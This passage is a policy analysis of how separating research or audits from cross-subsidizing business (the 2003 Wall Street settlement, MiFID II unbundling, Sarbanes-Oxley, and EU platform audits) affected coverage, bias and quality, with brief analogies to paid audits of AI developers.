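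Merkley and colleagues compared settling banks with other brokers, which controls fairly well for Regulation FD and decimal prices because both applied to every broker. The comparison controls less well for the collapse in IPOs, which hit underwriters, the banks that sell new shares to investors, much harder than other brokers. In the study's data, brokers that underwrote IPOs adjusted their analyst numbers to IPO volume almost five times as strongly as brokers that did not. This supports the idea that banking income paid for research, but it also means that the settling banks would probably have cut more analysts than other brokers in a slump even if regulators had done nothing.

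Merkley and colleagues tried to rule this out. The gap between the two groups remained when they excluded technology analysts, and when they allowed the settling banks to respond differently to market conditions after the rules. They found no gap when they repeated the comparison around the 1991 recession. These checks make it unlikely that the slump explains the whole gap, although the 1991 recession did not follow an IPO boom like that of the late 1990s.

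In another check, Merkley and colleagues found that, even excluding the settling banks, brokers that underwrote IPOs lost more analysts than brokers that did not. They take this as evidence that the fines were not the cause. But these underwriters faced only the milder NASD and NYSE rules, which Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) found "largely ineffective" at reducing the influence of investment banking on research. If these firms lost analysts even though bankers kept their influence, the slump is the more plausible explanation. This argument is not decisive, because the milder rules may have raised costs without removing the influence, but it does suggest that the estimate for the settling banks includes some effect of the slump.

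Premise 1 of the Wall Street argument was that the separation cut analyst coverage. Coverage began falling before the separation, which counts against the premise, but it fell more steeply at the banks that settled, which counts in its favour. The premise is reasonably well supported for those banks, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Support is weak for the whole market, because the total number of analysts held up and smaller brokers expanded.

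There is less evidence on whether small companies suffered most. IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014), a commentary, says that many small and mid-sized companies saw coverage "decline or disappear altogether". Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, said in a statement carried by Markets Media that it was no coincidence that research on such companies had shrunk since 2004. This fits the model, but a trend over two decades could have many causes, including the 2018 European rule that required investors to pay for research separately. Robert Cook, who heads the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that succeeded NASD, agreed with Uyeda that the settlement had outlived its purpose. But his *Time to Move On* attributes the shrinking coverage to "a variety of factors".

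### The departure of star analysts

A count of analysts gives a novice the same weight as the best specialist in the industry. Guan, Lu, Wong and a colleague instead studied "stars", the analysts whom fund managers vote onto an annual list of top performers. The Rotman School of Management, where two of them teach, reports that the departure rate of stars at investment banks rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% after. The rate did not change at other firms. Nearly a third of the stars who left went to hedge funds, private equity and other firms that invest money themselves.

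Lower pay is the obvious explanation. Median pay for analysts at one large investment bank fell from about $1.15 million in 2001 to $647,500 in 2005, almost entirely because of smaller bonuses, according to data cited in *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures* (2015), a paper from the Wharton School. But 2001 pay still reflected the boom, so bonuses would have fallen somewhat even without the settlement. Regulation FD may also have contributed. Choi and colleagues found that a star analyst added 1% to 2% to a broker's share of trading in a stock before the regulation took effect, and that stars mattered less for market share afterwards.

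The comparison with other firms is stronger evidence that the settlement caused the departures than the pay figures alone. If hedge funds had just been hiring more people, stars at other firms should have left more often too, unless the funds mainly wanted people from large banks. The departures also reduced the depth of research. The stock market had reacted more strongly to reports by the stars who left than to those by their replacements, which suggests that the replacements had less to tell investors. A bank could therefore cover as many companies as before and still produce worse research.

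The Wharton paper compares groups within banks, each serving one industry, and finds that those that lost a star analyst then won a smaller share of the business of selling new shares. The loss was larger where the stars were better. IPOs handled by these groups also had a higher cost of equity capital, the return investors demand for buying the shares. The effect was strongest for hard-to-value companies.

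This fits the view that good research had helped investors understand unfamiliar companies and so accept a lower return. Alternatively, star analysts may have talked up the shares and investors may have paid too much, in which case some of the increase in cost was a correction. Causation may also run the other way, because a star has more reason to leave a group whose business is already declining.

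### Less biased, but better?

The settlement reduced bias at the banks it covered. Researchers usually measure this bias by comparing affiliated analysts, whose employer does banking work for the company they cover, with unaffiliated analysts who cover the same or similar companies. A falling market can make both groups more pessimistic without changing the gap between them.

Counting recommendations would exaggerate the effect of the reforms. GAO reports that the ratio of buy to sell recommendations fell from 35 to 1 at one point in the late 1990s to 3 to 1 in June 2003. But the ratio began falling in mid-2000, two years before the NASD and NYSE rules, and some of the decline came from relabelling. Madureira's *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (2004) found that eight of the ten original settling banks introduced new rating systems, and that "hold" had often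 meant "sell".

Madureira found that, before the rules, a broker that had underwritten a company's shares had 50% higher odds of issuing an optimistic rating than an unaffiliated broker. If the unaffiliated broker had a 50% chance of being optimistic, for example, the underwriter had a 60% chance. After the rules, the difference largely disappeared.

A later study by Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach, which GAO summarises, also found that the excess of buy recommendations largely vanished, although affiliated analysts remained less willing than others to issue a hold or sell. Five of the six studies in GAO's review that examined general optimism found that it had fallen. The sixth, by Boni, found that analysts at the settling banks had become more optimistic relative to their own rating scales, but it did not adjust for other influences on their ratings.

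Corwin and colleagues found that bias fell substantially at the twelve settling banks but persisted elsewhere. This is good evidence that the settlement had an effect, since a general change in attitudes on Wall Street would have affected every bank. It also suggests that the strict separation required by the settlement worked, while the milder separation required by the industry rules mostly did not. But the settling banks had also paid large fines, attracted hostile publicity, and could expect harsher treatment if they offended again, which may explain some of the difference.

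In *Bias in Affiliated Sell Side Analyst Recommendations*, Carapeto and Gietzmann (2004) found that affiliated analysts in Britain were slower than unaffiliated analysts to downgrade a company and quicker to upgrade it, and that this gap also narrowed after the settlement. But Britain cannot be used to estimate what would have happened without the new rules, because it was partly under them too. US banks dominated the London market and applied the rules to their operations worldwide.

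It is much less certain whether investors gained. Dong studied trading around changes in recommendations from 2000 to 2006 and found that small traders went from losing money to making it, while large traders' profits fell. But according to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, a later study of analysts' top picks found that recommendations improved for institutions but not for ordinary investors. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right, but together they give little support to a general claim that small investors benefited.

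Dong also found that investors became more confident in research from banks outside the settlement but not in research from the settling banks, perhaps because the scandal had damaged the settling banks' reputations. Corwin and colleagues found that the bias persisted at banks outside the settlement, so if both findings are right, investors gained confidence in the research that had improved least.

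The quality of research did not clearly improve either. GAO describes three studies of whether recommendations became more profitable to follow, and only one found that they did. In three of four studies, investors found recommendations no more informative than before, or less so. One study found that investment banks' earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other firms' forecasts. Staff at an investment firm told GAO that research had become more independent "but not necessarily better".

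Losing analysts can make the remaining research more biased. Merkley and colleagues studied 52 broker closures and mergers between 1994 and 2008, which removed analysts for reasons unrelated to how well they forecast. When an industry lost one analyst, the average error in earnings forecasts rose by nearly 3%, and so did the optimistic bias. This happened even for companies that had kept all their own analysts, presumably because the remaining analysts in the industry faced less competition. Separating research from investment banking may therefore undo part of the intended reduction in bias if it also removes analysts.

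### The independent research that banks had to buy

Regulators had tried to protect the supply of research. The ten original banks committed $432.5 million over five years to independent research, an average of $86.5 million a year. Each bank paid for research chosen by a consultant acceptable to the regulators, and in this respect the scheme resembled the fourth degree of financial independence.

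Critics doubted from the start that the independent research funded by the settlement would last. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short*, the finance professor Andrew Metrick saw little evidence that investors would pay enough to support many independent firms once the settlement money ran out. In the same article, the law professor John Coffee warned that independent firms might try to please the banks to keep their contracts. The consultants' authority should have limited that danger, but it did not bring the firms other customers.

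The duty ended for most of the banks in July 2009. *Independent Analyst Research Fades*, by the law firm Cooley, describes how the settlement helped independent research firms at first, but not for long. Analysts whose pay had fallen left the banks to set up their own firms, and investors became more willing to use them. GAO reports that settling banks sometimes failed to tell customers about the independent research, so some customers may never have known it existed.

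The scheme was also not designed to fill the gap that the model describes. The banks had to supply research from three independent firms, but nothing in the published terms directed the money towards research on companies that had lost their analysts. A consultant could meet the requirement by buying a third opinion on the oil producer.

Other ways of paying for research emerged meanwhile, and IR Impact's 2014 commentary lists company-sponsored research among them. A small company that had lost its analyst could pay someone to write about it. This restored coverage, but being paid by the company under review can give a researcher a more direct reason to please it than the old banking subsidy did.

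### The end of the settlement's terms

The separation of research from banking outlasted the requirement to buy independent research. In March 2010 a federal court removed many of the settlement's terms, mainly those that industry rules already duplicated. But it left in place the terms that kept bankers out of research budgets and coverage decisions and kept the two departments physically apart. It also refused a request to let bankers and analysts discuss market trends without a compliance officer present.

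In 2015 FINRA introduced Rule 2241, which applies industry-wide. The banks still bound by the settlement asked the court in June and December 2025 to end what remained of it, and the SEC agreed on 5 December, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The court granted the request in Morgan Stanley's case on 16 December, according to a case database at NYU Law (2025), and Cook confirms that the court approved the changes. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the Wall Street Journal that the change could corrupt analysts again. Cook replied that Rule 2241 covers over 250 firms that the settlement never reached, and that analysts at several settling banks had broken the rules on soliciting business in 2014, while the settlement was in force.

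Now that the settlement has ended, researchers can study whether lifting it increases coverage. If the banks it covered now add small companies faster than other brokers do, that would strengthen the case that the settlement had reduced coverage. If they do not, that would be weaker evidence against it, because most of the old subsidy remains unavailable. Rule 2241 still forbids banks to base analysts' pay on their contribution to banking business and bars analysts from soliciting that business.

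## Analyst coverage after Europe required separate payment for research in 2018

In January 2018 the European Union made fund managers pay for stock research separately from trading. The rule left analysts in the same jobs at the same banks and brokers, so it is a cleaner test of the effect of a change in payment than the 2003 settlement. The average European company lost roughly 6% to 10% of its analysts compared with companies in North America, but the remaining analysts' forecasts became more accurate. Britain and the EU have since reversed part of the rule, though British regulators admitted they had little proof that the rule had caused the fall in coverage.

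### How bundling worked

Fund managers invest money for pension schemes, insurers and savers, and pay brokers a commission to trade shares. European brokers used to set this commission above the cost of the trade and supply research in return for the extra. The commission came out of the clients' money, so the research seemed free to the managers who read it.

Suppose a fund manager trades £100 million of shares a year through one broker, which charges 0.15%.

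1. Before 2018, the clients' fund pays the broker £150,000. The trades cost £50,000 to carry out, and the other £100,000 pays for research. The clients see one figure for trading costs.
2. From January 2018, the broker must quote two prices. The clients still pay £50,000 for the trades. The manager must either buy the research out of its own profits or charge clients through a separate account with a research budget agreed in advance.
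3. Faced with a bill for £100,000, the manager decides that it needs only £75,000 worth of research. The broker has £25,000 less to spend on analysts.

The rule was part of MiFID II, the second version of the EU's main directive on financial markets. British regulators had worried about bundling for years, according to the *UK Investment Research Review* (Kent, 2023), a report to the British government. Bundling hid the cost of trading and could lead managers to choose a broker for its research when another would have given their clients a better deal. Most managers responded to the rule by paying for research themselves.

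The 2003 settlement had separated analysts from investment bankers, whereas MiFID II required separate payment for analysts' research. In the earlier model of a bank's coverage decision, MiFID II reduces the trading income, *a*, and does not change the banking income, *b*. The rule also allowed managers to spend as much on research as before.

If managers spent less on research, one reason could be that some of it had never been worth its cost. But research is also hard to keep private, so a manager may hope to learn its findings without paying. Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms*, predicted a fall in coverage partly for this reason. Coverage could therefore shrink even where investors as a group would have gained from keeping it.

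### How many analysts companies lost

Three academic teams compared the change in coverage of European companies with the change at companies outside the rule's reach.

Guo and Mota (2021) compared EU companies with American ones and found that analyst coverage of the EU companies fell 7.67%, according to *Unbundling of Analyst Research* (2020), Columbia Business School's summary of their work. Fang and colleagues compared companies in 30 European countries with American and Canadian ones from 2015 to early 2019. The average European company had 7.19 analysts before the rule and lost 0.44 of an analyst, or about 6%, relative to the comparison group.

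Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019), in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, excluded British companies and counted analysts who made quarterly forecasts. They found that the number fell by about 10%, or 15% among companies that had at least one such analyst before the rule.

The timing suggests that the rule caused the drop. Lang and colleagues found no downward trend in Europe until the last quarter of 2017, when brokers already knew the rule was coming. Coverage then fell sharply and stayed low throughout 2018, while American coverage hardly changed.

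Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), by contrast, found no evidence of a material fall in coverage, and its own count showed limited change for smaller British companies. The FCA's *Implementing MiFID II* describes a review that ran from July 2018 to March 2019 and included a survey of 40 firms that buy research. These firms had cut their budgets for outside stock research by 20% to 30%, but most said they could still get what they needed.

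| Study | Affected companies | Comparison group | Change in analysts per company | Largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Mota | EU | US | −7.67% | Large companies |
| Fang and colleagues | 30 European countries, including Britain | US and Canada | About −6% | Small companies |
| Lang and colleagues | EU without Britain | US | About −10% | Medium-sized companies (−25%), then large ones (−13%) |
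| FCA | Smaller British companies | None | "Limited change" | None found |

The FCA's review is the weakest evidence of the four on coverage. It had no comparison group and relied heavily on buyers who had just saved money, and the FCA was judging rules it had helped introduce. Its finding may still be right for the companies it counted. Britain had restricted bundled payments in stages since 2006, so the 2018 rule changed less there than elsewhere. Larger British companies may also have fared worse than the small ones. Markets Media's *MiFID II unbundling damaged research and liquidity in London's main market* reports on a later study, co-written by Ru Xie of the University of Bath, which found harm in the market where most of Britain's bigger companies trade.

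The academic studies may overstate the fall in coverage because they count only analysts whose forecasts appear in a commercial database. Some brokers told the FCA they feared that sharing forecasts with such databases would break the new rules. If some stopped sharing but kept writing research for clients, the studies would record a loss of coverage that had not happened. The FCA saw no sign that contributions had changed materially, so withheld forecasts probably explain only a small part of the fall.

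### Did large or small companies lose most?

Guo and Mota found that the coverage losses were concentrated in large companies, and Lang and colleagues found no significant change for small ones. Fang and colleagues instead found the losses concentrated in smaller companies. The share of European companies that lost their last analyst rose from about 1% before the rule to 8% after it, and most of that increase remained after comparison with North America. The 238 companies that lost all coverage in the first year were smaller, younger and less profitable than those that kept it.

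The disagreement comes partly from measuring different things. Suppose every large company goes from 20 analysts to 17, while every small company starts with one analyst and one in ten loses that analyst. Large companies have lost 15% of their analysts and small ones 10%, so the average loss is greater among large companies. But the only companies left with no coverage are small.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Fang and colleagues also found that small companies lost more analysts on average. Companies with few analysts can easily lose them all. To keep this from driving the result, Fang and colleagues called a company small if its assets were low for a company with that number of analysts. A mid-sized company with an unusually large following could therefore count as small, and a big company with unusually few analysts could count as large. This may be why as many as 6.2%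 of their "large" European companies lost all coverage, against 10.4% of the small ones. Lang and colleagues sorted companies by total assets alone.

The samples also differ. Analysts issue quarterly forecasts for few European companies, and the companies in Lang and colleagues' sample averaged only 1.82 such analysts before the rule. Some had none, which makes a fall in coverage among small companies harder to detect.

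Both patterns make economic sense. The twentieth analyst on a famous company adds little, so a manager who has to pay will drop that research first. A small company's only analyst may add a lot, but few managers own the shares and want to pay for the work. The evidence that coverage of large companies fell is firmer, since two studies that define size in ordinary ways agree on it. The number of companies left with no analyst is less certain. Fang and colleagues gave a different figure, 334, in a 2019 draft of their paper, so the number evidently depends on how they assembled the data.

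### Fewer analysts, better forecasts

All three academic teams found that forecasts of company earnings became more accurate. The simplest explanation is that the least accurate analysts left. If three analysts have average errors of 4%, 6% and 11%, the group's average is 7%. When the third leaves, the average falls to 5%, even though the other two have not improved.

Fang and colleagues tested this by following the same analyst on the same company before and after the rule. Errors still fell relative to North America. Lang and colleagues also compared each analyst's work before and after the rule and found the same. Analysts leaving cannot produce this result, so at least some of those who remained must have done better work.

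Guo and Mota argue in *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality* that bundling research with trading made it hard to separate the value of an analyst's research from the trades it brought in. Once research had its own price, analysts had to compete on its quality. Lang and colleagues found that analysts followed fewer companies, forecast more items for each and took longer to revise their forecasts. Later forecasts are easier to get right, but both studies controlled for how far ahead each forecast looked.

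The evidence on which analysts left is mixed. Guo and Mota found that inaccurate analysts dropped out, and Fang and colleagues, in their 2019 draft, also found larger past errors among analysts who stopped covering a company. But in a 2023 revision of their paper, Lang and colleagues report that the more accurate, experienced and senior analysts were more likely to leave brokers and join fund managers. Both findings can be true, because analysts may stop covering companies they forecast badly without leaving their jobs, while the best analysts receive offers from elsewhere. If the best analysts did leave, those who stayed improved enough to outweigh the loss.

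More accurate forecasts from each analyst did not necessarily leave investors better informed, because investors often rely on the consensus, the average of all forecasts for a company, and losing analysts can make that average less accurate. If *n* analysts make independent errors of typical size *σ*, the typical error of their average is *σ*/√*n*. When a company goes from 7.19 analysts to 6.75, each analyst's error has to shrink by about 3% to keep the consensus equally accurate. When it goes from two analysts to one, the error has to shrink by 29%. In practice, losing an analyst matters less than this because analysts tend to make some of the same mistakes. If a company loses all its analysts, better forecasts for other companies don't make up for the loss. The 2019 draft found no significant change in the accuracy of the consensus, which fits a trade-off between having fewer analysts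 and having more accurate ones.

Lang and colleagues found that, after the rule, share prices moved more when an individual forecast came out, which suggests each forecast contained more news. But there were fewer forecasts, and together they accounted for less of the movement in prices. More news reached investors only when companies announced their earnings. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which usually means shares have become harder to trade. Fang and colleagues found the same but were cautious, because MiFID II also changed the rules on trading.

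Accuracy improved, but one kind of bias got worse. Lang and colleagues found that analysts issued more "buy" and "strong buy" recommendations, with no significant rise in negative ones, and more often lowered their earnings forecasts, which made the forecasts easier for companies to beat. Earlier research had found that company managers give better access to analysts who both recommend the stock and lower their forecasts. Lang and colleagues suggest that analysts needed inside contacts more once they had to persuade fund managers to buy their research. The rule may therefore have removed one conflict of interest but strengthened another, which came from analysts' need for access.

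Some research also moved out of public view. Fang and colleagues found that European fund managers employed more analysts of their own after the rule, and that these analysts asked more questions on companies' earnings calls. Their work helps only the manager who employs them. Companies filled some of the gap themselves, though what a company says about itself cannot replace an outsider's opinion. *The Effects of MiFID II on Voluntary Disclosure* finds that EU companies gave investors more guidance about future earnings, which offset some of the damage to trading.

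These results seem to contradict the finding by Merkley and colleagues that losing analysts makes the remaining forecasts worse. The results probably differ because the analysts left for different reasons. When a broker closes, investors want as much research as before, and the remaining analysts face fewer rivals. Under MiFID II, investors wanted less research, and the remaining analysts had to compete harder for the money investors still spent on it.

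### The partial reversal

Britain began to loosen the rule in 2021, after leaving the EU. It again allowed combined payments for research on companies worth less than £200 million, and the EU also made exceptions.

Kent's review, published in July 2023, recommended that managers again have the option to pay for research and trading together. Its evidence was largely the views of people in the industry, some of whom sold research and would gain from the change. Many said that brokers were replacing senior analysts with junior ones who had more companies to cover, but others disputed this.

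Kent did not blame MiFID II for the whole decline. Respondents generally agreed that British coverage had begun to shrink well before 2018, as commissions fell and pension funds moved out of British shares. Pension funds and insurers owned 52% of the shares in listed British companies in 1993 and less than 5% in 2020. Kent also warned that bundling would not guarantee more research on any particular company, and proposed a separate platform to commission research on small companies.

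The government accepted the recommendations, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Investment Research Review Signifies Further EU-UK Divergence on Unbundling Research Rules* (2023). The FCA's *Payment Optionality for Investment Research* (2024) allowed "joint payments" from 1 August 2024. These differ from the old bundling because a manager must still identify the cost of research, set a budget that does not depend on how much it trades, check each year whether the research is worth the money, and tell clients what they are paying. The final rules, described in Regulation Tomorrow's *PS25/4 investment research payment optionality for fund managers* (2025), extended the option to firms that run pooled investment funds. The EU made a similar change in its 2024 Listing Act, a package of laws intended to make its stock markets more attractive, and gave member states until June 2026 to apply it.

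The FCA made its decision mainly for practical reasons. The separate research accounts were cumbersome, especially for small managers, and British firms had trouble buying research from the United States, where bundling remained normal. Evidence that unbundling had reduced coverage played a small part. The FCA had seen some evidence of declining coverage in Britain but "less evidence on the causal link" to the payment rules, and it expected its decision to have a neutral or slightly positive effect on the wider market.

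Coverage had not clearly recovered by then, since responses to the FCA in 2024 still described a decline. The 2021 exemption also gives little reason to expect joint payments to bring analysts back. Few managers used it, and the FCA abolished it when it introduced the broader option. Britain and the EU changed their rules at different times, which allows a better test. If coverage of British companies rose between August 2024 and June 2026 compared with coverage in EU countries that had not yet changed their rules, joint payments would be a likely cause. If coverage rose in both places at once, the cause would more likely be something else, such as a stronger stock market.

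### What Europe adds to the Wall Street argument

European data cannot prove Premise 1, that the 2003 separation cut analyst coverage in the United States, but they make it more believable that the settlement caused some of the losses at the banks it covered. European coverage fell when the 2018 rule took effect, and there was no market crash at the time that could also explain the drop. The European losses were modest on average, which also fits the American record, where the total number of analysts held up.

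The European evidence more directly supports premise 2, that coverage falls because a cross-subsidy is lost. Analysts kept the same employers and faced no new separation from bankers, yet coverage fell when the method of payment changed. This subsidy came from trading rather than investment banking, and MiFID II did not remove it completely. Independent research firms told the FCA that large banks were still selling research below cost and covering the loss from other business. Fang and colleagues note that American investors had begun to worry that their commissions were paying for research used by Europeans. Ending the subsidy completely might have reduced coverage further.

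Coverage fell by much less than spending. The British firms in the FCA's survey cut their research budgets by 20% to 30%, while the academic studies found that coverage fell by 6% to 10% on average. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that lower prices accounted for part of the cut. A 25% loss of income for AI evaluators would therefore not necessarily remove 25% of evaluations.

The European result also depended on the buyers' freedom to buy less research. Fund managers who didn't want to pay the new charges could drop research they didn't need, such as a twentieth analyst's opinion on the same oil company, but AI developers covered by the Illinois Act will have to buy an audit every year, however little they value it.

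## Auditors paid by the company they audit, with access guaranteed by law

Listed companies in the United States must also buy an audit every year, and they choose and pay the auditor. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Hundreds of small auditors left the market and fees rose steeply, but companies still got their audits because they could not stay listed without them. Newer audits of online platforms in Europe can be shallow even though the law gives auditors full access.

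### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Large accounting firms used to advise many of the companies whose accounts they checked, which gave them a reason not to upset the managers who bought the advice. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* set new rules for auditors of listed companies:

- An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or provide several other services while auditing it. Anything else, such as tax advice, generally needs advance approval from the client's audit committee.
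- The audit committee, a group of the company's directors, hires, pays and oversees the auditor. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company.
- The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to colleagues after five years, though the firm can stay.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year.
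- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets auditing standards and inspects auditors. A levy on listed companies pays for it.

The Act comes close to the third degree of financial independence, the ban on other business, but it still allows auditors to give the client tax advice. It does not reach the fourth degree because the audit committee, which chooses the auditor, is part of the client. But the managers who prepare the accounts no longer make that choice.

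### Why companies let auditors in

The Act forbids managers from deceiving or coercing an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify that they have told the auditor about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls and about any fraud involving managers. The Act does not give auditors a general right to search a company's files.

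The company's need for an audit opinion is probably a stronger guarantee of access than the law. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) explains that a company must have one before it can sell securities to the public or list them on an exchange. If a company refuses to show its auditor a set of loan contracts, the auditor can report that it is unable to give an opinion, without seeking a court order. The company then has to produce the contracts or risk losing its listing.

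The same need gives companies a reason to care about independence. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, an auditor must comply with the independence rules to issue a valid opinion. A company that hires a conflicted auditor may therefore have to pay for a second audit.

### Small auditors left, but their clients found others

*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients each left the market after the Act. GAO counted 434 US firms that still audited a listed company in 2006. The two counts may define auditors differently, but a large share of auditors clearly left.

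The auditors that left were worse on average than those that stayed. They were more likely to have avoided the profession's own peer reviews or broken the Board's rules, and they had received harsher reports from reviewers and inspectors. The data on rule-breaking may exaggerate the difference, because an auditor that already planned to leave had little reason to follow the Board's rules. Their former clients were then more likely to receive a "going concern" warning, which means the auditor doubts the company can stay in business. DeFond and Lennox take this as a sign of better auditing.

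DeFond and Lennox credit the Board's inspections with the improvement, but the timing complicates this slightly. Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, place the exits between 2002 and 2004. The Board inspected only the largest firms in 2003 and did not reach small ones until 2004, so many small auditors must have left before being inspected, perhaps because they expected to do badly or thought that preparing would cost too much.

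The Act's other costly requirement, an auditor's report on the company's internal financial controls, cannot have driven out many small auditors directly. It applied to larger listed companies from late 2004, and the smallest were still exempt when GAO reported in 2008. The consulting ban may have contributed, since a small firm that both kept a client's books and audited them had to give up one job. But the ban would have affected competent firms as well as poor ones, so inspection better explains why the firms that left were of low quality.

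Coverage held up despite the exits. GAO's data include 3,617 listed companies with revenue below $100 million in 2002 and 3,643 in 2006, all of them with an auditor. The four largest accounting firms went from 1,606 clients in this group to 794. Staff from those firms and others told GAO that the firms were short of resources after the Act and the collapse of their rival Arthur Andersen, and either resigned from small audits or raised their prices. Small auditors took over most of this work, increasing their share of the group from 45% to 69%. These figures leave out any company that gave up its listing to avoid the cost, so they may slightly overstate how well coverage held up.

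### Fees and the lost discount

Between 2000 and 2006, the median audit fee as a share of the client's assets nearly tripled for companies with revenue above $1 billion and more than quadrupled for those with revenue below $100 million. The median small company then paid about $111,000 a year, and the median large one about $3.2 million.

Most of the rise in audit fees seems to come from extra work. Of the companies that told GAO their fees had gone up since 2003, 84% gave the audit of internal controls as one reason. Small and mid-sized auditors blamed more complex accounting rules, new auditing standards, preparation for inspections and staff costs. Fees rose most steeply for the smallest companies, although most of them did not yet need an audit of internal controls, so that requirement cannot be the whole explanation. It may still have raised their fees indirectly, if large firms hired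 away the accountants whom small auditors needed.

The independence rules probably contributed to higher audit fees too. Officials at the US Department of Justice and others told GAO that auditors had become less likely to sell audits cheaply to win consulting work. Consulting had subsidized audits, much as banks' other business had subsidized their stock research, and the consulting ban removed much of that subsidy. If an audit cost $1 million to carry out, a firm might have charged $800,000 before the ban because it expected to make $300,000 from consulting for the same client. After the ban, it would have to charge at least $1 million to cover its costs.

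Banks could drop companies from their stock research when the subsidy ended because nobody had to buy that research. An auditor that loses its subsidy raises its price, and a listed company has to pay it. So premise 2 of the Wall Street argument, that losing a cross-subsidy cuts coverage, seems to hold only where buyers are free to stop buying.

### Large companies with nobody left to hire

The concentration among large auditors came from mergers and the loss of Andersen, not from the independence rules. The eight largest firms had merged into five by 2000, and Andersen dissolved in 2002 after prosecutors indicted it over its work for Enron. GAO (2003) found that the remaining four audited over 78% of US public companies, and that those companies made 99% of public companies' sales. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the four firms' share was 98% in both 2002 and 2006.

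But the rules make the concentration more of a problem. In GAO's later survey, 96% of large companies used at least one of the four firms for work other than auditing. Suppose a multinational wants to replace its auditor, and of the other three large firms, one is installing its accounting system, another runs its internal audit and the third values its acquisitions. None of them can become its auditor without giving up that other work.

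Ending a contract for banned work may not make a firm eligible to audit straight away. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) warns that a firm cannot audit any period in which it was not independent. If the multinational's financial year begins in January and the valuation work ends in March, the third firm has to wait until the following year. Some companies told GAO that they avoided this problem by keeping at least one large firm free of banned work.

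The evidence is less clear on how often companies get stuck. In GAO's survey, 57% of large companies said they had too few firms to choose from, up from 43% in a survey for its 2003 report. Among large companies that had kept the same auditor since 2003, 27% said the independence restrictions had mattered at least somewhat to that decision, including 9% who said they had mattered greatly. In June 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, described a recent presentation by a company that said the restrictions had left it with no choice of auditor (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). This is weak evidence of a general problem because it comes from one company with an interest in looser rules. Hohl denied that the SEC planned to weaken the rules.

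### Did the consulting ban improve audits?

There were serious arguments both that consulting fees might make an auditor reluctant to challenge a client and that consulting might teach the auditor where the client's accounts were likely to go wrong.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* that companies that paid their auditors more for services other than auditing showed more signs of adjusting their profits, which supports the first view. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) questioned this result because much of the link disappeared when they measured those adjustments differently.

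In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied restatements, in which a company admits that its published accounts were wrong. Restatements are a more direct sign of a failed audit than unusual profits. They found no significant link between restatements and fees for designing financial systems or running internal audits, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors had fewer restatements, which fits the idea that auditors learn something useful from other work. But restatements were more common among companies that paid their auditors more for a miscellaneous group of other services.

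All three studies use data from before the ban took effect, so none measures its effects. Comparing misstatements before and after 2002 would not isolate those effects either, because inspections, internal-control audits and the fall of Andersen all came at about the same time. The evidence gives little reason to think that the ban on systems design and internal audit prevented many misstatements, and some reason to think that a ban on tax advice would have done harm. The ban may still have made investors trust audits more, which these studies did not test.

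### What inspectors found

The Board's inspectors check whether an auditor collected enough evidence to support its opinion. According to PCAOB (2024), about 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022 fell short in at least one respect, up from 29% in 2020. In those audits, the auditor had not done enough work to know whether the accounts were right, though the accounts were not necessarily wrong. The law guaranteed these auditors access, and their clients needed their opinions, so lack of access probably does not explain most of the failures.

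The four largest firms did better than the rest. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they reviewed at these firms in both 2022 and 2023. The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and to 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026). At EY, one of the four, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. By the post's calculation, the latest drop is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

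The rate may have fallen because the auditors improved, because the inspectors became more lenient, or because the inspectors selected different audits. The SEC, which oversees the Board, has recently replaced all but one of the Board's members, cut its budget and required it to shed staff. The post suggests that Board members may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but describes this as speculation because the process is confidential. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the Board has proposed to stop requiring the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

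Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Board's inspections seem to have removed some of the worst auditors, which supports the idea. But its recent troubles show that an inspector can also lose its independence, in this case to the government that appoints it.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act extended compulsory audits to a field with no established auditors. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. Cooley compares these audits to those Illinois will require of AI developers.

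The auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result. It may not sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before or after the audit. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Unrelated consulting is allowed, so the rules are looser than Sarbanes-Oxley's. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises, and must answer questions. The platform must also check the auditor's skills and independence, following steps in an EU regulation that EU Reporter describes.

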